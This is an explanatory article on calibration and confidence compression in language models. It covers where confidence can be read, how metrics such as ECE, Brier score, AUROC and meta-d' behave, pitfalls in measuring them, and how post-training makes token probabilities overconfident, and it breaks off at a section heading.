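# Calibration and confidence compression in language model outputs

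## Where confidence can be read in a language model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and assistants built on such models can also write down how sure they are of an answer. If an assistant is asked for the capital of France, then for the year in which some minor treaty lapsed, and each time for the probability that its answer is correct, it may well write "95%" after both. The model is calibrated if about 95 in every 100 answers given this figure are right. Its confidence is compressed if questions of very different difficulty receive nearly the same figure. Compressed confidence is little help in deciding which answers to check, even when it is calibrated.

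Real assistants often report the same confidence for many different questions. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a more extreme case in Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with public weights. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 292 of its 296 usable reports were exactly 100, while 60% of the answers were right. The AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It was 0.502 for these reports, and guessing gives 0.5. When Kumaran used the probabilities that the same model assigned to the answer letters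 as the confidence, the AUROC was 0.80. That figure comes from a different sample (500 questions, 49% right), so the size of the gap is not exact, but a model that almost always writes 100 would score near 0.5 on any sample.

It matters a great deal where confidence is measured in a language model, and tracing an answer from the prompt to the output text helps show why.

### From prompt to written answer

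Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a plain account of the steps. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to the vector at each position and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

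$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where the attention term brings in information from earlier positions and the feed-forward term works on the position itself. The running sum is the residual stream. The vectors it holds, at every layer and position, are the model's internal states.

At the last position the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one raw score per token, a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

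$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ flattens the probability distribution, and lowering it sharpens the distribution. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. A decoder then picks one token, either by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable token. It adds that token to the context, and the model repeats the computation for the next one.

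A stated confidence, such as the "95" after an answer, is a token or two that the model generates the same way it generates any other text, without a separate gauge. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this process in an earlier Google model, Gemma 3 27B. Information about the answer gathers at the first position after it, then moves to the colon that precedes the confidence rating, where the unembedding matrix converts it into the written rating. The readout is all the steps that lead from an internal state to a token probability or a stated confidence.

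### Four readings

The earliest place to read a model's confidence is its internal state, using a probe. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts something from the internal state's vectors. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, gave models a prompt that asked only for an answer, recorded the residual stream, and fitted a linear formula to predict how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts. The formula's output is a measure of confidence that does not appear in the text. The method needs access to the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers, so most users of commercial assistants can't use it.

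Confidence can also be read from token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, apply the softmax to the option letters alone, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Raw values may need correcting. Kumaran had to divide Gemma 4's logits on MMLU-Pro by 4.5, a temperature fitted on separate questions, to bring its probabilities near its accuracy. Token probabilities are less informative when no single token carries the answer, as in free text. A related problem arises with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working first, because the answer may be nearly settled before the model reaches the answer token. Among seven pairings of a reasoning model with a benchmark, Kumaran found four in which stated confidence separated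 right answers from wrong ones better than the token probability did. Some services do not release token probabilities. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, name OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock.

Anyone who can send a prompt can send it repeatedly and see how far the answers agree. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, illustrate this with the question of where Charles Babbage was born. If five samples give Cambridge and two give London, the entropy of the answers is 0.86 bits; if all seven agreed, it would be zero. The measure is called semantic entropy because answers with the same meaning count as one. It takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that it scores the question, not the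 particular line of reasoning that produced a given answer. It is also coarse with few samples, because with four samples each answer's share can only vary in steps of a quarter.

The easiest way to read a model's confidence, and often the only one available, is to have the model state it as a number or phrase. Kumaran's numeric prompt asks for an integer from 0 to 100, Zhang and colleagues use 0 to 10, and other prompts offer labelled classes such as "Almost certain". The number may not measure exactly what the prompt asks for. In Kumaran's experiments, it was better at predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer than whether the answer was right.

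### The stages of training

All of these readings depend on the model's stage of training. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a useful example because *Olmo 3* (2025) documents every stage. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers first train a model to predict text in a long pretraining run, followed by mid-training and an extension to longer documents. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as further training on next-token prediction, using pairs of prompts and good responses. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates answers and a fixed rule checks them; the older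 reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a learned reward model instead of the rule. Text prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, whereas the later stages reward it for outputs that win a comparison or pass a check. Across 30 models, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions often had token probabilities close to 1 and stated confidence close to the top of the scale.

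### Too high, too uniform, too alike

Complaints about model confidence tend to conflate overconfidence, uniformity and coarseness. GPT-5.2 is overconfident when it reports 95, since only 85% of those answers are right. A model that is right on 70% of all questions and reports 70 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports have no resolution, meaning they don't separate the answers that are likely to be right from the others. A coarse scale can still be informative. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 used 21 of the 101 possible values, with three of them covering 85% of its reports, and still reached an AUROC of 0.88.

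The remaining fault is output narrowing, also called mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose variety. For example, an assistant asked a hundred times to name a character in a story may keep giving the same few names. There is no correct name, so calibration in the ordinary sense does not apply. But if post-training makes repeated answers more alike without making them more accurate, agreement among samples, when read as confidence, will overstate how reliable the answers are.

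High confidence and uniform confidence need different remedies. Suppose a model answers three groups of ten questions, and its internal estimates of being correct are 30%, 60% and 90% for the three groups. Suppose also that these estimates are accurate, so it answers three, six and nine questions correctly. If it reports 85%, 90% and 95%, its reports are too high by an average of 30 percentage points. Anyone with a set of marked answers can correct them by reading 85% as 30%, 90% as 60% and 95% as 90%. This works because the reports already rank the groups correctly, and the AUROC is 0.78 both before and after the correction.

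If the model reports 95 for all thirty answers and eighteen are right, the best relabelling changes every 95 to 60. This removes the average error, but the corrected reports are still useless for choosing which answers to check. Their AUROC is 0.5 because they are the same for the group at 0.3 as for the group at 0.9. The model's internal states may still differ between the groups, but one would have to read those states directly to find the difference.

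A model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones even when its values are inaccurate, but in other cases it separates them poorly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated confidence separated right from wrong about as well as a probe did (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger (0.093 and 0.044). Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. Mapping each stated value to its observed accuracy can correct such errors, at least on questions from the same source. It would not have helped on questions from one other news outlet, where the stated confidence lost most of its ability to separate right from wrong (AUROC 0.587). Nor would it help the assistants of 3 to 9 billion parameters in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).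 They report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, although probes on the same questions reach AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Where the spread can be lost

When confidence reports bunch together, the internal estimate may never have differed between cases, the readout may have discarded the differences, or the choice of a single token may have hidden them.

Podolak and Verma argue that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek has no hidden confidence estimate to report, and must explore alternatives in writing before its stated confidence is informative. They tested the model on 270 questions. When it answered without any reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Long forced reasoning raised this to 0.88. Better answers don't explain all of the gain, since on factual questions about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from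 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed (0.51 to 0.53).

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment did not measure the model's internal states, and a faulty readout would produce the same poor numbers. Its own comparison is also evidence against the strong version of the claim. Semantic entropy over ten short answers, generated without reasoning, reached 0.88, so the model's distribution over answers did differ between questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. The model lacked a way to sum up that distribution in one pass.

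Miao and Ungar argue that the residual stream contains information about how likely the model is to be right, but that the generation process fails to use it. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, their probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's measured accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probability correlate at only 0.135 on average at the level of individual questions, which is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it. The main doubt is that the probe, which researchers trained on graded answers, may detect features of hard questions that play no part in any estimate the model itself makes.

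The last point of loss is the easiest to picture. Suppose that on one question the model gives the first digit of its confidence a probability of 0.95 for "9" and 0.05 for "8", and on another 0.6 and 0.4, with "5" certain to follow in both. A decoder that takes the most probable token writes 95 twice. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover the difference by weighting each digit by its probability:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens}=d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units}=d)$$

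which gives 94.5 for the one question and 91 for the other. On four classification tasks, the written reports of the model Qwen3-32B took between 8 and 12 distinct values; the weighted ones took at least 630. The gain in resolution was far smaller, from an AUROC of 0.661 to 0.670. Most of the new values, in other words, are fine gradations that say little more about which answers are right. They are still useful to someone who must set a cut-off. To keep only answers that are at least 98% accurate on a task of judging film reviews, a user of the written numbers has to throw out 39.7% of the cases, and a user of the weighted numbers 28.1%.

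Reading confidence from the whole probability distribution helps only if some probability remains on the tokens the model doesn't choose. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that left little there. In scenarios that called for doubt, the model expressed certainty 80% of the time when it answered on a numeric scale where 5 meant certain, but 14% of the time when it could answer in words. On average, most of the probability in those scenarios was already on "5" before the decoder chose a token, so reading the whole distribution would add little.

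## How calibration and compression are measured

The standard measure of calibration cannot detect compression. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. For $N$ answers, with $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

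A model that reports its overall accuracy every time therefore scores a perfect zero.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. If $f_i$ is the reported probability and $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the mean of $(f_i - c_i)^2$, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a methods guide for psychologists, give the usual way to split it. Group the answers by reported value $f_j$, and let $\bar c_j$ be the accuracy within a group and $\bar c$ the accuracy overall. Then

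$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar c(1-\bar c)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j-\bar c_j)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(\bar c_j-\bar c)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and it is highest when that share is half. The calibration term, like ECE, compares reported confidence with accuracy, but it squares the gaps. The resolution term is the variance of accuracy across the reported values. It is zero when accuracy is the same at every value, so that answers marked 0.9 are right just as often as answers marked 0.5. AUROC also measures resolution, but it uses only the order of the reported values.

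### One hundred questions, four ways of reporting

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, 45 in one half and 15 in the other. The table compares four ways it might report its confidence. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.24 in every row.

| Reports | ECE | Brier | Calibration term | Resolution term | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the easy 50, 0.3 on the hard 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
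| 0.95 on every question | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on the easy 50, 0.5 on the hard 50 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The AUROC of 0.81 is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher reported confidence, counting ties as half. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and the two tie in 750, which gives (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81.

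ECE is zero both for the model that always reports 0.6 and for the one that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, so a low ECE does not rule out total compression. More compressed reports can even have a lower ECE. The model that reports 0.7 and 0.5 ranks the questions correctly and only understates the difference between them, yet its ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score does better here, but it can mislead when comparing models that differ in accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines one model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%, and another that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong. The second model's confidence identifies every error, which makes it much more useful. Yet the Brier scores are close, at 0.09 for the first model and 0.074 for the second, because the first model's higher accuracy lowers its base-rate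 term.

Binning can also hide compression. If the model in the table reported 0.62 on the easy questions and 0.60 on the hard ones, both values would fall into the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE would be 0.01. Grouping by exact value instead would give 0.29. Dai and Wang warn that the estimate also becomes unreliable when a model uses only two or three values for most of its reports, because most bins are then empty or nearly empty.

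### Slope and spread

The calibration slope is a more direct test of whether reports are too close together. It comes from a logistic regression of correctness on the log-odds of the reported confidence:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

A calibrated model has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A slope $\beta$ above 1 means accuracy changes faster than the reports do, so the reports are too close together. In the last row of the table, the reports of 0.7 and 0.5 have log-odds of 0.85 and 0, while the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 have log-odds of 2.20 and −0.85. The slope is 3.05/0.85, or about 3.6. If the model had reported 0.95 and 0.90 instead, the slope would be 4.1. The slope therefore measures compression at the top of the scale as well as in the middle, and $\alpha$ reflects the general level of the reports.

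The slope cannot be computed if every report is the same. If a model scatters its reports at random between 90% and 95%, the slope is near zero, as it would be if the reports were wildly exaggerated. A slope above 1 therefore reveals compression only when the reports still rank the cases at least partly in the right order. Reports of exactly 0 or 100% are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. In Dai and Wang's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% in 68.4% of cases. An analyst who replaces 100% with 99% enters log-odds of 4.6, while one who replaces it with 99.9% enters 6.9, so the two will get different slopes from the same reports.

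The simplest measures of spread ignore correctness and count values. Dai and Wang found that the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of the reports of each of their six models, and that no model used more than 28 different values. The entropy of the reports was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, where an even spread over the whole scale would give 6.66. (How these figures change with the scale is a separate matter.)

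A coarse confidence scale can still be informative, as GPT-5.2's is, and more values do not guarantee better separation. Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick used more values than GPT-5.2 (28) but had a lower AUROC (0.84). A high top-three share is a reason to suspect compression, but confirming it requires other evidence that the cases differ, such as the accuracy within each reported value or a probe.

When a confidence method produces only a few distinct values, it can also distort measures that cover every possible cut-off. One is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the answers a user keeps against the share the user rejects. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed it for five confidence methods on four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B. Agreement among four samples ranked first, at 0.808, when they joined the points on the curve with straight lines, but last, at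 0.683, when they used steps. Steps are correct because straight lines include cut-offs between the method's few values that no user can choose. The probability of the label token, which varies continuously, scored 0.723 both ways.

### Allowing for how hard the task is

AUROC tends to rise as a task gets easier, even if the model uses the information available to it equally well. Psychologists encountered this problem in human subjects and addressed it with signal detection theory, which models a choice between two options.

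Take the task of deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces some amount of evidence $x$ on a line. For positive reviews $x$ follows one normal distribution, for negative reviews another, both with a variance of 1. The observer answers "positive" when $x$ is above some criterion. The distance between the two means is called $d'$ and measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds apart:

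$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive reviews called positive, $F$ is the share of negative reviews called positive, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An observer with $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.16$ has a $d'$ of about 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence, and is more confident the further $x$ lies from the criterion. Its $d'$ and criterion then determine how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. For an observer that favours neither answer, the AUROC is 0.66 for a $d'$ of 1, 0.80 for 2 and 0.90 for 3. At a $d'$ of zero it is 0.5, because every right answer is right by chance. Two models could therefore have AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.90 and still judge their own answers equally well.

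Maniscalco and Lau's measure, meta-$d'$, turns this calculation round. It starts from the confidence ratings and asks what $d'$ an ideal observer would need in order to produce them. In practice, researchers find the value by maximum likelihood. They adjust meta-$d'$ and the cut-offs between confidence levels until the predicted ratings for right and wrong answers best match the observed ones, while holding the criterion, relative to $d'$, at the value that the answers themselves imply. Meta-$d'$ and $d'$ are in the same units, so their ratio makes sense:

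$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence used to produce the answer. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) interprets a ratio above 1 as confidence that also draws on information that wasn't used to produce the answer.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the standard form to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used at least 10,000 trials. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models lost some but not most of the available information. For GPT-5 and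 DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but the AUROC did, rising and falling with $d'$. The two measures disagreed in one comparison, where Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative texts.

The ratio can miss compression. The curves that describe ideal observers of different ability do not cross, so a single division of the reports into high and low is enough to fit meta-$d'$, and a model could reach a ratio of 1 with only two confidence values. Fleming and Lau point out that noise in the evidence behind a rating and variation in the cut-offs between ratings both lower the ratio, and meta-$d'$ does not distinguish them. In a language model, a ratio of 0.7 could equally reflect a poor internal estimate or a poor readout of a good one.

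Published ratios for language models do not all measure the same quantity. The formula Dai and Wang give for meta-$d'$ is that of an older measure, type 2 $d'$. It converts the shares of right and wrong answers that received high confidence to $z$ values, then subtracts the value for wrong answers from the value for right ones. Fleming and Lau advise against this measure because it assumes normal distributions of equal variance for right and wrong answers, which is false even when the distributions for the two options are normal with equal variance. As a result, the measure changes with the general tendency to report high confidence. It is therefore better not to compare Dai and Wang's ratios, which range from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, with those of Servajean and Servajean.

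$d'$ is not defined for open questions, because a model that names a river or an author is not choosing between two options. Cacioli shows that if one treats "right" and "wrong" as the two options, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of correctness by confidence, so their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. The current version divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness, which gives 0 for useless confidence. This measure is 0.30 for the model in the table that reports 0.9 and 0.3. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on 5,000 trivia questions, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence.

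### What the protocol changes

All of these measures depend on the answers being marked correctly. When checked against human judgements, Cacioli's automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With a better scorer, Mistral-7B fell from first to third of the four models on the information measure (0.328 to 0.206). A perfect inverse ranking between the models' accuracy and how informative their confidence was also weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second dataset.

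Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a worse case in an audit of small open models. Their main confidence results cover five instruction-tuned models, five benchmarks and five prompt wordings, with 500 questions for each combination. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the scorer took the first character of each reply as the chosen letter. One prompt asked for reasoning first, so replies began with words such as "Let" or "Looking", and average accuracy appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised measured accuracy to 0.76. The faulty scorer would have made a well-calibrated model look overconfident by more than 60 percentage points.

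Measuring confidence from token probabilities involves further choices, such as what text to put before the answer, as Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. One prompt asked for a short best guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they computed the probability of its tokens. This text was either the question and the word "Answer:" (the bare context) or the full prompt that had produced the answer (the original context).

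The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 in the bare context and 0.757 in the original one. Stated confidence did not change and had an AUROC of 0.702. A researcher who used the bare context would therefore conclude that stated confidence is the better signal, while one who used the original context would conclude the opposite. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases in which the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in both contexts.

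Average ECE was almost the same in the bare context (0.309) and the original one (0.308), although the mean token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the original one, and these opposite errors happened to be about the same size.

Most of the change comes from the instruction in the prompt. With "Answer:" placed directly before the answer, adding an instruction to answer as briefly as possible raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability did not improve it. The instruction likely helps because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence, so the probability of a bare name depends as much on phrasing as on knowledge. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. When the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, changing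 the context shifted the difference in AUROC between the two signals by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. Larger models do not seem less sensitive to context on free-text answers, since models of up to 72 billion parameters showed a shift at least as large.

Confidence scores also depend on which string's probability one computes. Replacing the model's own answer with the dataset's reference answer lowered the mean score in the original context from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. This improvement is illusory, because a reference answer gets a high probability mainly when the model has already given that answer, and anyone who had the reference would not need a confidence score. Using the probability of the first token instead of the geometric mean over all tokens moved the ECE comparison by a further 0.05 or 0.06. The choice of ECE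 estimator moved it by at most 0.027, and the number of reversals stayed at eight with anything from 5 to 50 bins. The choice of bins can cause problems in constructed examples, but it was the smallest problem in these data.

A correction fitted under one prompt can do harm under another. When Kim and Kang recalibrated token probabilities within the same context, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the original one. When they applied each correction in the other context, both scores rose to about 0.32. This is worse than reporting the overall accuracy for every question, which scores at most 0.25.

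Stated confidence also depends on the exact wording of the answer. Kim and Kang supplied answers to trivia questions and had the model write only the probability. The model gave the dataset's preferred form of a right answer a probability 0.114 higher than another accepted form of the same answer, but only 0.074 higher than a plausible wrong answer. It therefore rated the wrong answer slightly higher than the other accepted form.

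Karmakar and Chatterjee describe another choice, which arises even when the answer is a single letter: whether to use the letter's raw probability or divide it by the total for all the option letters. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the other option letters a combined 0.05, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.65. The confidence in B is 0.30 if raw and 0.86 if normalised. Papers report both versions simply as ECE. Across the 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B judging film reviews, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

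Karmakar and Chatterjee used the normalised version to compare small models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on MMLU-Pro. The questions have ten options, and these models rarely answer them correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
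| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and rewording the request to ask for a percentage did not reverse the result for any model. The result does not generalize to the four easier benchmarks, where the difference between the two ECEs was mixed in sign and often near zero. The table also does not establish that the stated figures are compressed, because it gives no AUROC and ECE shows only that they are far too high.

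Some replies contain no usable number and are excluded before metrics are computed. With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on film reviews and 0.6% on news topics. It usually gave one with other prompts, so its average rate across prompts was a seemingly tolerable 60 to 70%. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore left out any combination with fewer than 80% readable replies. As a result, each row of the table uses only two or three of the five prompts.

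## Why post-training sharpens token probabilities

Base models tend to have calibrated token probabilities because of the loss they minimise in pretraining. At each position, the model gives the token that actually comes next some probability $q$, and its log loss there is $-\log q$. Suppose that in some kind of context the next token is $i$ with a true frequency of $p_i$. The expected loss is then

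$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i + \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. A model therefore minimises its expected loss by matching the true frequencies. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93. The overconfident model has a slightly lower loss when the first word appears, but a much higher loss when the second does.

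These are frequencies in text, which can differ from the truth. If most web pages repeat a misconception, a perfect text predictor will give it a high probability.

No real model reaches the minimum, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) show in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration requires much less. They group a model's possible answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and use the total probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule for adjusting each level of confidence would reduce its log loss. For example, if a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss by 0.023 per question. They assume that pretraining finds improvements this simple, but prove only weaker versions of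 that claim.

The adjustment is simple only if the model can predict its final answer before it starts writing, since the adjustment begins with the probability of the first token. Predicting the answer is easier for a short factual question than for a maths problem that needs several steps. To test the idea, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to the base versions of Qwen2.5 to predict the model's final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, calibration was better in the settings where the add-on predicted those answers well.

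### Early results on chat models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on questions with lettered options. The probabilities the largest models assigned to the letters were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

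In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. Dividing logits by a temperature $T$ is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.76 and 0.24. Fitting the temperature to questions with known answers is called temperature scaling. Because one temperature largely repaired the calibration without changing which option was most probable, the RLHF model must have kept most of the relevant information in its probabilities. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature cannot repair.

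Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of log probabilities in Meta's Llama-2-70B. They then compared the chat model's probabilities with its stated confidence. Because token probabilities were often unavailable, they estimated an answer's probability from how often it appeared in ten samples. The table gives their results for Llama-2-70B-Chat, where "scaled" means after temperature scaling and AUC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, not AUROC.

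| Dataset | Confidence | ECE | ECE, scaled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Share of samples | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.865 |
| | Stated | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.793 |
| SciQ (science exams) | Share of samples | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.707 |
| | Stated | 0.196 | 0.053 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Share of samples | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.407 |
| | Stated | 0.386 | 0.172 | 0.502 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three datasets but also a lower AUC on two of them. The AUC comparison does not isolate resolution, because this AUC also rises with accuracy and the two methods can produce different answers. For GPT-4, stated confidence was better calibrated on all three datasets, with an ECE of 0.024 versus 0.078 on trivia.

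Temperature scaling improved the calibration of confidence estimated from the share of agreeing samples much less than it had improved that of Anthropic's RLHF model. The small number of samples probably explains part of this. If all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 1, and temperature scaling can't change it because 1 raised to any power is still 1. The model's actual probability might have been 0.93 or 0.9999, which a temperature could have separated.

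### Newer open models

The pattern still holds in more recent open models, at least when they answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 samples per question on two maths datasets and two factual ones. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the instruction-tuned versions were overconfident.

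These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show signs of the same problem. Kumaran needed a temperature of 4.5 for Gemma 4, compared with Anthropic's 2.5, although the two figures come from different tests. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) treats it as already known that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration.

It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO) added. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, as pretraining does. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction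 tuning made open models visibly overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, regardless of the tuning dataset. In models that went through supervised fine-tuning alone, label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the observed token to all the others, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

The two findings are compatible. Log loss favours calibration on the data that a model trains on, and fine-tuning data usually contains one response per prompt. A model that fits this data closely will put nearly all its probability on that response, even if other responses are just as good. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore cause some overconfidence, but preference training added much more in the Mistral comparison.

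Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their working on maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their working were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

### What reward training aims for

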